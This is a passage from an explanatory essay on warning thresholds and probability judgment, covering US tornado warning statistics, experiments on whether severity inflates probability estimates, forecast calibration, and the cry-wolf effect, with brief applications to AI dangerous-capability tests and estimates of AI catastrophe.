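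The service got worse on these two measures, but it also raised fewer false alarms. In *Warnings (Tornado) Facts*, a 2016 conference talk, Brooks and Correia put the drop in the false-alarm ratio at about 6 percentage points, from roughly 75%. A higher threshold explains both the extra misses and the drop in false alarms. Torres (2018), in *How Close Is The National Weather Service To 1-Hour Tornado Warnings?*, took similar declines on the first two measures to mean that the service's forecasting skill had not improved. A loss of skill would explain the extra misses, but it would not by itself lead forecasters to raise fewer false alarms.

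Calculating d′ requires the false-alarm rate, which depends on the number of correct rejections, and nobody records that number. It should include rotating storms that forecasters watched and rightly issued no warning for, but not clear skies over Kansas. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the cases forecasters seriously considered was a tornado, which means 900 other cases for every 100 tornadoes. The rough calculation below uses that assumption and the published averages.

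| | 2008–2011 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning in advance | 66% | 53% |
| False-alarm ratio | 75% | 69% |
| False alarms per 900 harmless cases | 197 | 118 |
| False-alarm rate | 22% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.2 | 1.2 |

From 2012, the forecasters seem to have been as good as before at telling tornadoes from other storms, but they seem to have wanted more evidence before issuing a warning. On the same figures, their warnings before 2012 fit the belief that a miss was about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and their later warnings fit the belief that it was about five times as bad. As with the Fed's inflation forecasts, this does not mean that anyone held those beliefs. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimates of how bad each kind of error really was, so they could not say which threshold was better.

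They checked several other explanations. Changes in the mix of weak and strong tornadoes account for less than a tenth of the fall in detection. The later years had fewer large outbreaks, when tornadoes are easier to forecast, but harder conditions should have increased false alarms, which instead fell. Warnings for severe thunderstorms hardly changed in 2012, and the Weather Service had not officially changed its procedures for tornado warnings. However, after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, forecasters came under pressure to reduce false alarms for tornadoes but not for thunderstorms.

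The typical warning also became shorter in 2012, from about 45 minutes to about 30. A 30-minute warning would miss a tornado that forms in the 40th minute, so shorter warnings may explain some of the lost detection and lead time, even where forecasters acted on the same evidence as before.

### How safe is the assumption of one in ten?

Brooks had already used the same assumption in 2004 to argue that forecasters lowered their warning threshold in the late 1990s while the quality of their warnings stayed about the same. The following year, a Weather Service meteorologist objected that Brooks had given no objective rule for separating the difficult cases, which enter the calculation, from the easy ones, which don't. He asked how far the results depended on the assumed share of one in ten, and suggested that this share might have changed as some difficult situations became easy to judge or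 the reverse. The apparent change in threshold might then have been a change in the dividing line between easy and difficult cases.

On the first question, according to Brooks's 2020 slides, a different share of tornado cases changes the size of d′ but not the overall pattern. The 2012 figures fit this fairly well. If one case in twenty was a tornado, d′ went from about 1.7 to 1.6, and if one in five was, it went from about 0.4 to 0.6, so neither share implies a large loss of skill.

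The second objection is harder to answer. If one in ten difficult cases produced a tornado before 2012 and one in five did afterwards, the same record implies that d′ fell by half, from 1.2 to 0.6. It seems unlikely that the number of difficult cases per tornado halved so suddenly, but the warning record can't rule it out. Brooks and Correia also calculated correct warnings as a share of all correct warnings, false alarms and misses, which doesn't require the missing number. This measure stayed roughly constant too, which supports their reading, although it depends partly on the threshold.

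### Three goals and one threshold

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government, has since reviewed the record up to 2022 for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The Weather Service has three official goals for tornado warnings: a detection rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes, and a false-alarm ratio of no more than 71%. IDA's December 2025 summary, *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance*, reports that the service met the false-alarm goal in nine of 12 years but consistently missed the goals for detection and lead time.

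Cusick (2025), in *NWS failing to meet tornado warning standards, IG finds*, presented the review's findings as a failure to give people enough advance warning. That is accurate with respect to the goals, but a raised warning threshold would also lead the service to meet one goal and miss two. In the full review, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) could not determine the cause of the decline, but they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation as a possible one. They also found that the service had met its lead-time goal for the most damaging tornadoes since 2008. Weaker tornadoes, which are about 97% of the total, lower the average lead time.

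In 2005 the service had the opposite problem: it was missing its false-alarm target. Its parent agency, NOAA, explained that with the technology of the time, detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media found the extra false alarms "tolerable" in return for better detection and longer lead times. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the goals for detection and false alarms together, because forecasters can always meet one at the expense of the other.

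Meeting all three goals more easily would require better evidence. The evidence seems to have improved in the early 1990s, when d′ rose, most likely because of new Doppler radars. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) describes a newer system, Warn-on-Forecast, as able to give up to two hours of lead time. The laboratory moved it to the Weather Service as a demonstration in 2025.

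### Tests for dangerous AI capabilities

Suppose an AI developer tests whether its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and adds extra safeguards to any model that scores above a threshold. The scores of dangerous and harmless models will overlap. A harmless model may score high because it has memorised textbook answers, and a dangerous one may score low because the testers did not find the right prompts.

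If the developer lowers the trigger, it will catch more of the dangerous models but also restrict more of the harmless ones, and raising the trigger does the reverse. Suppose the scores follow the same normal distributions as before and the developer wants to catch 90% of dangerous models. It will then also flag 61% of harmless models with a test that has a d′ of 1, 24% with a d′ of 2, and 4% with a d′ of 3. Only a better test can reduce both kinds of error at once. For example, the developer might watch amateurs attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help instead of giving the model a written exam.

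If a company changes its test and its trigger at the same time and then reports fewer alarms, outsiders can't tell whether its models are safer, its test is better or its trigger is higher. They can't compare the alarms with a long record of outcomes, as Brooks and Correia did, because no such record exists for AI catastrophes and near misses. Safeguards make one harder to build, because when they prevent harm, a correct alarm may look like a false one.

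A developer could still make a narrower measurement by training some models, under strict security, to have the dangerous capability and mixing them with models that lack it. Testers who don't know which is which would record what share of each kind the test flags. Swets and his colleagues stress that the truth about each case has to come from somewhere other than the test under study, so the developer would need separate evidence of what each model can do. If the developer published the two rates with its trigger, outsiders could judge the quality of the test separately from the developer's caution.

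## Do people judge worse outcomes to be more likely?

In the cases so far, somebody had a reason to make a forecast or an alarm cautious, but caution could also be unintentional. Given the same evidence, people may judge a terrible outcome to be more likely than a mild one, which psychologists call the severity effect. They have found it in several experiments, but it was small when people could see the true proportions for themselves, and in some studies they found the opposite.

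### A "slight chance" of skin cancer

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. Most people gave a higher probability for a slight chance of stomach trouble than for a slight chance of skin cancer, although skin cancer is more serious. Stomach trouble is also more common, and people allow for base rates when they interpret vague words. For example, they take "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in London than for rain in Cairo. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, explains that the base rates hid an effect of severity. People who thought they were equally prone to both illnesses gave the higher probability for skin cancer.

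The effect also depended on the scenario. Harris (2009) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, that it was reliable only in a set of four scenarios: a coffee drinker's bad stomach, a wart, a twisted ankle, and a flu shot with life-threatening side effects. Only the flu shot was really dangerous, so anything else unusual about it could have produced the same result.

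Politeness also makes probability words hard to interpret. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has cancer may call it "possible" to soften the news, so a patient who takes "possible" to mean 70% may have understood the doctor correctly.

### Poisoned apples and falling bombs

In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) avoided these problems by asking for numerical estimates and showing everyone the same pictures. Harris's thesis describes the experiments in full and includes two that are not in the article.

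Each picture showed an orchard as a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count in the time allowed. Yellow cells, which represented trees with bad apples, made up less than 5% of the first picture, half of the second and more than 90% of the third. Some participants read that a pesticide had made the bad apples fatally poisonous, and others read that the bad apples were sour. Everyone estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random.

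The participants who read about poison gave higher estimates in the original experiment, in a repeat of it, and in a third version with new colours and proportions. The table gives the results of all seven studies. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation between people that the factor accounts for, leaving aside the other factors in the design. The last column gives an approximate difference in percentage points, calculated from the published statistics.

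| Study | People analysed | Comparison | Partial eta squared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | Fatal or sour apples | .09 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | The same | .04 | 3 |
| 3 | 227 | The same, with new pictures | .02 | 3 |
| 4 | 61 | Bomb hits a city or empty fields | .001 | Not significant |
| 5 | 110 | The same, with a grid | .004 | Not significant |
| 6 | 192 | Fatal apples, farmer can or can't act | .03 | 3 |
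| 7 | 205 | Debris hits a town or wasteland | .02 | 2 |

These differences are small, considering that one group was imagining a dead child and the other a child with a sour apple. The odds formula for weighted errors gives a rise from 50% to 55% for someone who thinks an underestimate is only 1.2 times as bad as an overestimate. Ordinary misjudgment had a larger effect. In the first two studies, the sour-apple group put the smallest proportion at 13% on average, when it was under 5%.

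In Studies 4 and 5, a bomber was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb. The bomb would land at random inside a circle on a map, either in a river, where it would do no harm, or on land. The land was a crowded city for some participants and empty fields for others. Severity made no detectable difference, even after Harris laid a grid over the map to make it look more like the orchard. The margins of error were about 5 points in Study 4 and 3 points in Study 5, so an effect as small as the one in the orchard could have gone unnoticed.

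Harris suspected that the two stories differed in whether anyone could still act. The farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb. Study 6 therefore used only the fatal apples. In one version, the farmer had tried everything to keep his daughter away and failed. In the other, he wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her. Estimates were about 3 points higher when the decision was still open.

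Study 7 tested for the effect with a story in which the Royal Air Force was considering a training area where debris might fall on a town or, for other participants, on wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for advice, but not when it had no other airspace to use. This is weaker support than it seems, because the interaction test, which checked whether severity had a larger effect when the air force had a choice, was not statistically significant. Harris relied on separate planned comparisons and on a test of the whole predicted pattern, which was significant. Study 6 is better evidence that control matters, though it compared two stories about fatal apples and had no group that read about sour ones.

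### Why would severity raise an estimate?

Weber attributes this to asymmetric loss. A patient who underestimates her risk of skin cancer may skip a check-up that would have saved her life, while one who overestimates it wastes an afternoon at the clinic. Weber suggests that people start from a best guess and then imagine how the true figure might differ from it. If the outcome is frightening, they spend more time imagining higher figures, which raises their final estimate.

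People seem to adjust other uncertain quantities similarly. In a 1979 experiment, participants judged the true value of a used car after seeing several estimates. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with a Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might settle on $2,150. If that person could lose money by misjudging the price, the estimate might fall to $2,025 for a buyer or rise to $2,275 for a seller.

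If this account is right, the effect should disappear when overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, and reverse when overestimates are more harmful. Harris adds that a wrong estimate does no harm if nobody will act on it, which would explain the bomber results. Fear alone explains them less well. The poisoned apples were equally frightening in both versions of Study 6. People also tend to feel more afraid when they have no control, so fear should have raised the estimates of participants who read that the farmer could do nothing.

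Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a different mechanism. High stakes arouse people, and they mistake their arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. If so, both very good and very bad outcomes should seem more likely. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, repeated this work directly and with new designs but could not reproduce the results. Their combined analysis favoured no effect. Harris's thesis also includes four studies of good outcomes, none of which found any effect on probability estimates. This counts against the arousal account and part of Weber's, since she expected people to overestimate the likelihood of good outcomes too.

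Neither explanation settles whether severity changes people's credences or only the probabilities they report. Harris thinks severity probably changes credences. Participants who wrote in afterwards asked how accurate they had been, which people who had exaggerated on purpose would be unlikely to ask. He also cites an experiment in which pairs of people bargained over a used truck and privately estimated each other's limits. The estimates were too optimistic, even though the other side never saw them. When the pairs revealed their real limits at the end, some participants thought their opponents were lying.

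That experiment was about prices, though, and some participants in an older one deliberately misreported their probabilities. Participants could win or lose money depending on which bag of chips they had picked, and could also earn money for accurate probabilities. Some raised their estimates for the bags that would lose them money, as insurance. A researcher could test the orchard effect by paying participants according to a proper scoring rule. If those who read about poison still gave higher numbers when exaggeration cost them money, they would probably believe those numbers.

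### Weather warnings in Southeast Asia

Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, ran two studies with 363 weather professionals, some recruited through a meteorological college. The forecasters read about the possible impact of a weather event and its numerical likelihood, then issued a warning by ticking a cell in a grid. The rows ran from very low to high likelihood and the columns from minimal to severe impact. Forecasters could therefore mark an impact as severe without choosing a higher likelihood.

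Many of them moved up anyway. The pilot study had 150 participants and the main study 213.

| | Severity effect in pilot | Severity effect in main study | Gave severe impacts higher likelihoods overall | Preferred to do so when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No | Yes | 61% | 19% |
| Malaysia | Not included | No | 52% | 17% |
| Philippines | Yes | No | 47% | 19% |
| Vietnam | Not included | Yes | 79% | 32% |

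Indonesia and the Philippines swapped places between the two studies, so a lasting difference between their forecasters seems unlikely. The Philippine samples were small, with 37 people in the pilot and 32 in the main study. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that language may explain the weak results in Malaysia and the Philippines, where the survey was not in the participants' first language. Random ticking alone would lead up to half of the forecasters to give severe impacts higher likelihoods, and only Vietnam is far above that level in the fourth column.

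The researchers also compared each forecaster's likelihood ratings with their severity ratings. In all four countries, forecasters who gave higher severity ratings tended to give higher likelihood ratings. This evidence is less convincing than the main comparison because the forecasters chose the severity ratings themselves.

Experience with risk grids and with this type of warning made no difference to the effect. The forecasters also seemed largely unaware of it. When the researchers showed them two ways of filling in the grid, most preferred the one that ignored severity when rating likelihood, but their preferences were not significantly related to how they had responded earlier in the survey. The researchers caution that they did not design the survey mainly to measure awareness.

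The forecasters knew the numerical likelihood, so this study measures how people communicate a probability and provides little evidence about their credences. Their word choices may also reflect base rates. Severe impacts are rare, so a forecaster might reasonably call a 40% chance of one "high" and a 40% chance of a minor impact "medium", as long as readers understand that "high" means "high for this kind of event".

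In another task, the same forecasters read warnings and converted the likelihood categories into percentages. On average, they gave the same category a higher percentage when the impact was severe. Severity can therefore raise the judged likelihood twice, first when one forecaster picks a category and again when another interprets it. The effect on percentages was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam, partial in Malaysia and absent in the Philippines.

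### Evidence that points the other way

In several studies, people gave lower probabilities to worse outcomes. In 1965, Dean Pruitt and Robert Hoge showed people 24 flashes from two lights and asked how likely the next flash was to come from a particular light. Participants would win or lose up to 50 cents if it did. The more they stood to lose, the lower the probability they gave. Harris suspects that participants didn't expect an experimenter to take their money, in which case the low estimates were sensible.

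Base rates may explain some of the other examples. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, found that people assigned lower probabilities to the same words when they described a hurricane, which is both rare and severe. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) also found lower numbers for severe events. In one version of their study, they told participants how often a side effect usually occurred before asking what "rarely" meant on a drug leaflet. Severity made no difference in that version, but participants could have copied the number they had just read.

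A much larger literature reports that people are too optimistic about their own risks. Researchers typically ask people to rate how likely they are to get, say, heart disease compared with the average person, on a scale from −3 to +3. The ratings should average zero across the population, but the average is usually negative.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show that this can happen even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose that everyone somehow knows whether they will get lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK do. Those who will get it answer +3, the highest number available. The others are at slightly less risk than average, so they answer −1. The average is

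0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

The result looks like optimism even though everyone is right, because the scale is too short for the answers of the unlucky 6% to balance everyone else's. In five studies that corrected for this and similar problems, the researchers found no remaining optimism. In two of the five, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

The evidence for wishful thinking about threats is harder to dismiss. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns on a screen. Participants were less likely to correctly identify patterns that could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, and the effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.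 There was no wishful thinking about monetary gains, so Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important cause.

Asymmetric loss does not obviously predict the reverse severity effect that Engelmann and colleagues found. Harris's version of the theory predicts no effect if participants could do nothing about the shock. The tasks may bring out different habits. An overestimate is useful to a worried farmer, whereas someone waiting for a shock may feel better believing that it isn't coming. Most of the work that supports a severity effect and disputes the evidence for optimism comes from Harris and his collaborators, so independent replications would be especially useful.

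### Does caution need a biased belief?

Some evolutionary psychologists think biased judgments are useful. Haselton and Nettle (2006) develop error management theory in *The Paranoid Optimist*. Under this theory, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards whichever mistake did less harm over evolutionary history. A walker who mistakes a stick for a snake loses a moment, but one who fails to recognise a real snake may die. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) likewise argue in *The evolution of error* that biases can improve decisions when the facts are uncertain and one error is more harmful than the other.

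*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) agrees that cautious behaviour is beneficial, but argues that it doesn't require a biased belief. The walker can be justifiably 95% sure that the object is a stick and still walk around it. The threshold for taking the precaution is the same as for an alarm. It is a 50% chance of danger when both mistakes are equally bad and 25% when the worse one is three times as bad, so even a modest asymmetry makes a big difference to behaviour.

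As with the Fed's forecasts, an observer who sees only the caution can't tell what the walker believes. McKay and Efferson complain that error management theorists often treat the behaviour as evidence of the belief. Haselton and Nettle even define adopting a belief to include acting as if it were true.

McKay and Efferson also argue that accurate beliefs are better than biased ones if people can form them. Haselton and Nettle point out that when something is approaching, expecting it too early is safer than expecting it too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. A biased belief could be useful if something prevented people from forming accurate ones, for instance if the necessary brain circuitry used too much energy. It would then be better to err on the safe side than on the other. McKay and Efferson think error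 management theory still needs to explain what the obstacle is.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, compared the two explanations in a model and an experiment. When the errors in the task had unequal consequences, people made more of the less serious errors and fewer of the more serious ones. A cue meant to trigger a proposed evolved bias, a readiness to see somebody's intentions behind events, had no detectable effect on choices. The experiment shows that caution can be easy to produce without an evolved bias, but one failed cue is not much evidence against such biases in general.

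The orchard experiments test belief better than most of this research because they measured the probabilities people stated rather than what people did. But an estimate given to a farmer who is deciding whether to build a fence is partly advice, so someone who says 55% may accurately believe 50% and have raised the number out of caution.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The experiments dealt with apples, bombs, storms and electric shocks, so applying their results to judgments of AI risk is an inference. Applying them to forecasts by language models is a further inference, because all the participants were people.

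Harris's participants could also see the true proportions, while people forecasting an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. Their greater uncertainty could make the severity effect larger. Liefgreen and colleagues argue that forecasters who are less sure of their probabilities have more reason to adjust them when an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other. But Engelmann and colleagues found that ambiguity increases wishful thinking, which would lower the estimates. A critic who attributes a high p(doom) to fear, or a low one to denial, therefore needs evidence about the person who gave the estimate.

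Harris's account makes a testable prediction. If two groups see the same evidence about a dangerous AI project, the group that thinks a government can still stop it should give higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe than the group that thinks nobody can. An ordinary survey would not show this, because people who expect a government to step in have a good reason to think a catastrophe less likely. Researchers would have to ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is if nobody intervenes, as the farmer asked what would happen if his daughter picked an apple at random.

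## Do weather forecasters overstate danger on purpose, and do false alarms cost lives?

Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions a year and soon learn whether they were right. If they habitually overforecast, or state probabilities higher than the evidence supports, their records should show it.

### Too wet, or too dry?

When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain or snow for the same day, it fell only 5.5% of the time, which looks like deliberate overstatement. These forecasts come from a set of 169,163, made for the same day and up to nine days ahead. A possible motive is to avoid complaints, since someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day has less to complain about than someone who gets soaked. In recent surveys, people also gave worse ratings to forecasts they saw as misses than to those they saw as false alarms.

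Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the company's meteorologists, offer a more mundane explanation. Computers drafted each forecast and the company's staff could edit it, though they rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead. Staff changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 20% as much the same.

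The bias was largest from April to September, when the average same-day forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high, compared with 2.9 points in the colder months. That might be because staff added isolated storms more often in summer, but the company could have produced the same pattern by deliberately overstating the chance of rain when more people had outdoor plans.

The bias also had little effect on the company's overall score. Replacing every same-day 20% forecast with 5.5% would have improved its Brier score (the average squared error) only from 0.095 to 0.089. A forecaster can therefore have a good Brier score despite a serious bias at the low end of the scale, where forecasts of rare disasters fall.

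Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) made a much larger comparison in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. They checked 12.8 million probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts at 734 US weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. About 1.4 million came from the National Weather Service (NWS) and the rest from The Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather. The table combines their results with those of the earlier study. It shows the average forecast probability for the next day minus how often it rained or snowed, in percentage points, so a positive number means the forecasts were too high on average.

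| | April–September | October–March |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06 | +6.4 | +1.4 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | −6.4 | −3.0 |

The Weather Channel's summer bias had almost disappeared by the second study, although the two studies covered different places as well as different years. The other two forecasters underestimated the chance of rain in both seasons. The Weather Channel also underestimated it for days three to seven, and when it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, rain fell 84% of the time.

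Some of these errors come from how the forecasters displayed their numbers. The Weather Service did not show chances of 0% and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would. If the Service expected a 5% chance on half of all days and left those days blank, that alone would make its average forecast 2.5 points too low. Rounding also contributed to the errors. Many of the Service's mid-range forecasts would have been more accurate with five points added, as though it used 40% for any chance between 40% and 50%.

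In the clearest case of deliberate distortion, which had nothing to do with danger, The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed people would take them to mean "we don't know". But a 50% chance is more than twice the base rate, so such a forecast is quite informative. The company's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead clustered at 0% and 60%, and they were less accurate than forecasting the base rate every day would have been.

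Local news forecasts can also understate the chance of rain. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, recorded forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months. Two media outlets gave numerical chances of rain, and it rained on about 12% of the days for which they had forecast 0%. When one of them forecast seven days ahead, rain was slightly more common after its 0% forecasts (20%) than after its 20% forecasts (19%). The Weather Service's local office made a more dangerous mistake with temperature. When it forecast an overnight low just above freezing, the most common result was a low at or below freezing.

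Forecasters as a group don't seem to exaggerate the chance of rain, but ordinary rain is rarely dangerous, and they may treat severe events differently. The weather professionals in Southeast Asia who gave severe impacts a higher likelihood category were largely unaware of doing so, which suggests that forecasters can exaggerate without intending to.

### Do more people die where more warnings are false?

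A tornado warning doesn't state a probability, so it can't overstate one. Forecasters issue warnings knowing that roughly three in four will be false, and whether that is too many depends partly on how the public reacts. People may stop taking shelter after many false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect or the false-alarm effect. If they do, a low threshold for issuing warnings could lead to some of the deaths it was meant to prevent.

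In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and advance warning time. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

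They also found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. If that was still true in 2012, the higher warning threshold that forecasters seem to have adopted that year would have had little effect on the number of deaths.

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, and people can't misremember them in a survey. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe what anyone did after a warning. If the radar in one region gives a poor view of storms, forecasters there will raise more false alarms, and their correct warnings may also be vaguer about where the tornado is heading. More people could then die because of the vague warnings, even if nobody remembers the false alarms. A model can adjust for such differences only if somebody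 has measured them.

### What people do when the siren sounds

Two surveys of people's behaviour reached opposite conclusions. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to do anything to protect themselves, and in particular less likely to take shelter. The researchers called this the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between the ratio and protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

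In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most of the country's tornado deaths occur. They found no link between the actual false-alarm ratio in people's counties and whether those people said they had acted on a warning.

The next table puts both results on the same scale. It gives the change in the odds of taking action when a county's ratio rises by ten percentage points, calculated from the published coefficients.

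| | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The ranges barely meet, so the surveys really disagree, rather than one just being too small to detect what the other found. But the ranges allow only for chance differences between respondents, and both surveys had other problems.

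Trainor and colleagues selected 17 weather events and interviewed people in one county for each, so their 804 respondents had at most 17 different false-alarm ratios among them. If a few of the high-ratio counties happened to have fewer basements or weaker storms, the result could look like a cry-wolf effect. The true margin of error is probably wider than the one in the table. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, partly because interviewers called each number at most four times to finish while memories were fresh. About 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in the average county.

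Lim and colleagues had many more counties but a poor measure of the false alarm ratio in each. The average respondent's county had received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so a county with a long-run ratio of 88% could easily have a recorded ratio 9 points higher or lower by chance. The standard deviation across respondents was only about 14 points, so much of the variation was probably noise, which tends to hide any real effect. The ratios were also very high, averaging 87% to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. Perhaps people respond differently to a ratio of 50% than to one of 75%, but no longer notice the difference between 85% and 100%.

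Their respondents also had to recall what they did in a past tornado, and people may remember being more careful than they were. Lim and colleagues still advise forecasters who are "on the fence" to issue the warning. Their data alone are too weak to support that advice, especially since Simmons and Sutter's casualty estimates suggest that the extra warnings would do about as much harm as good.

### Do people know how many warnings are false?

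A simple version of the cry-wolf story requires people to notice false alarms, but in both surveys people's perceptions of how often they occurred had little or no connection with the local record. Lim's respondents estimated on average that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, less than half the true figure. In Trainor's survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, though more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of their counties.

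One reason is that, as Trainor and colleagues point out, the Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but has no routine way of telling the public that one was false. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of Trainor's respondents described it as a justified warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% as a warning issued without good cause. Others thought of a siren test, and a few said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

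Even a correct tornado warning looks false to most of the households it covers. According to The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)*, a tornado strikes less than 1% of the area under a warning. If 75% of warnings are false, the chance that a tornado will hit a particular house under a warning is below 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Cutting the false alarm ratio to 69% would raise that limit only to 0.31%, a difference no household could notice. Sheltering can still be sensible at 1 in 400, because half an hour in the basement is a far smaller loss than one four-hundredth of a life.

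It is hard to see how the local false alarm ratio could affect the behaviour of people who don't know it. Trainor and colleagues suggest that past false alarms may influence people even if they can't estimate how common false alarms are. The ratio could also be a proxy for something else about the county, such as how clearly local broadcasters describe the danger.

Lim and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. False alarms may not be the cause, because people who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often. When asked directly, 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Respondents mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false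 alarm.

In July 2020, a loudspeaker in Carnation, Washington, broadcast a warning that the dam upstream had failed and everyone should leave. A work crew had set off the system by accident, and seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. In the Nautilus article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor said he had driven to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the director of the local senior centre said the experience had left her organization better prepared.

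Carnation differs from a tornado county in ways that should make the cry-wolf effect stronger. The whole town learned that each alarm was false, and the alarms came from system faults unrelated to the state of the dam, whereas a false tornado warning usually follows a dangerous-looking storm.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of differences between counties because the experimenters decide who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to manage a town's roads. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to spread salt, then chose between paying for the salt and risking ice. According to the study's press release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet and PR Newswire, the 354 participants became less likely to follow the advice when it included nine more false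 alarms, which made 38 of the 56 recommendations to salt false. The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues add that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) report an online experiment that tested both kinds of error. As Nautilus describes it, people received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against an extreme one. People who often got false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting the reassuring forecasts.

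So the cry-wolf effect does exist, at least when people see the result of every warning. We can't infer from the laboratory results how large it is for tornadoes, where feedback is poor and lives are at stake instead of points. People who respond this way also aren't necessarily being foolish. If more of a system's warnings are false, each one is weaker evidence of danger, so a sensible person's credence after hearing it should be lower. Ignoring the warning is a mistake only if that lower credence is still above the person's decision threshold. After a tornado warning, it usually is for anyone with a shelter nearby. After a recommendation to salt the roads that is wrong two times in three, it may not be if salt is expensive and the roads are quiet.

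The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The experiments show that false alarms can reduce compliance in a game. The surveys are closer to real behaviour, but they can't separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of everything else that varies between counties. The casualty figures suggest that false alarms could be deadly, without showing that disbelief in warnings caused the deaths. A cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is plausible on this evidence, but any estimate of how many deaths it causes is unreliable.

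### Would a probability work better than more warnings?

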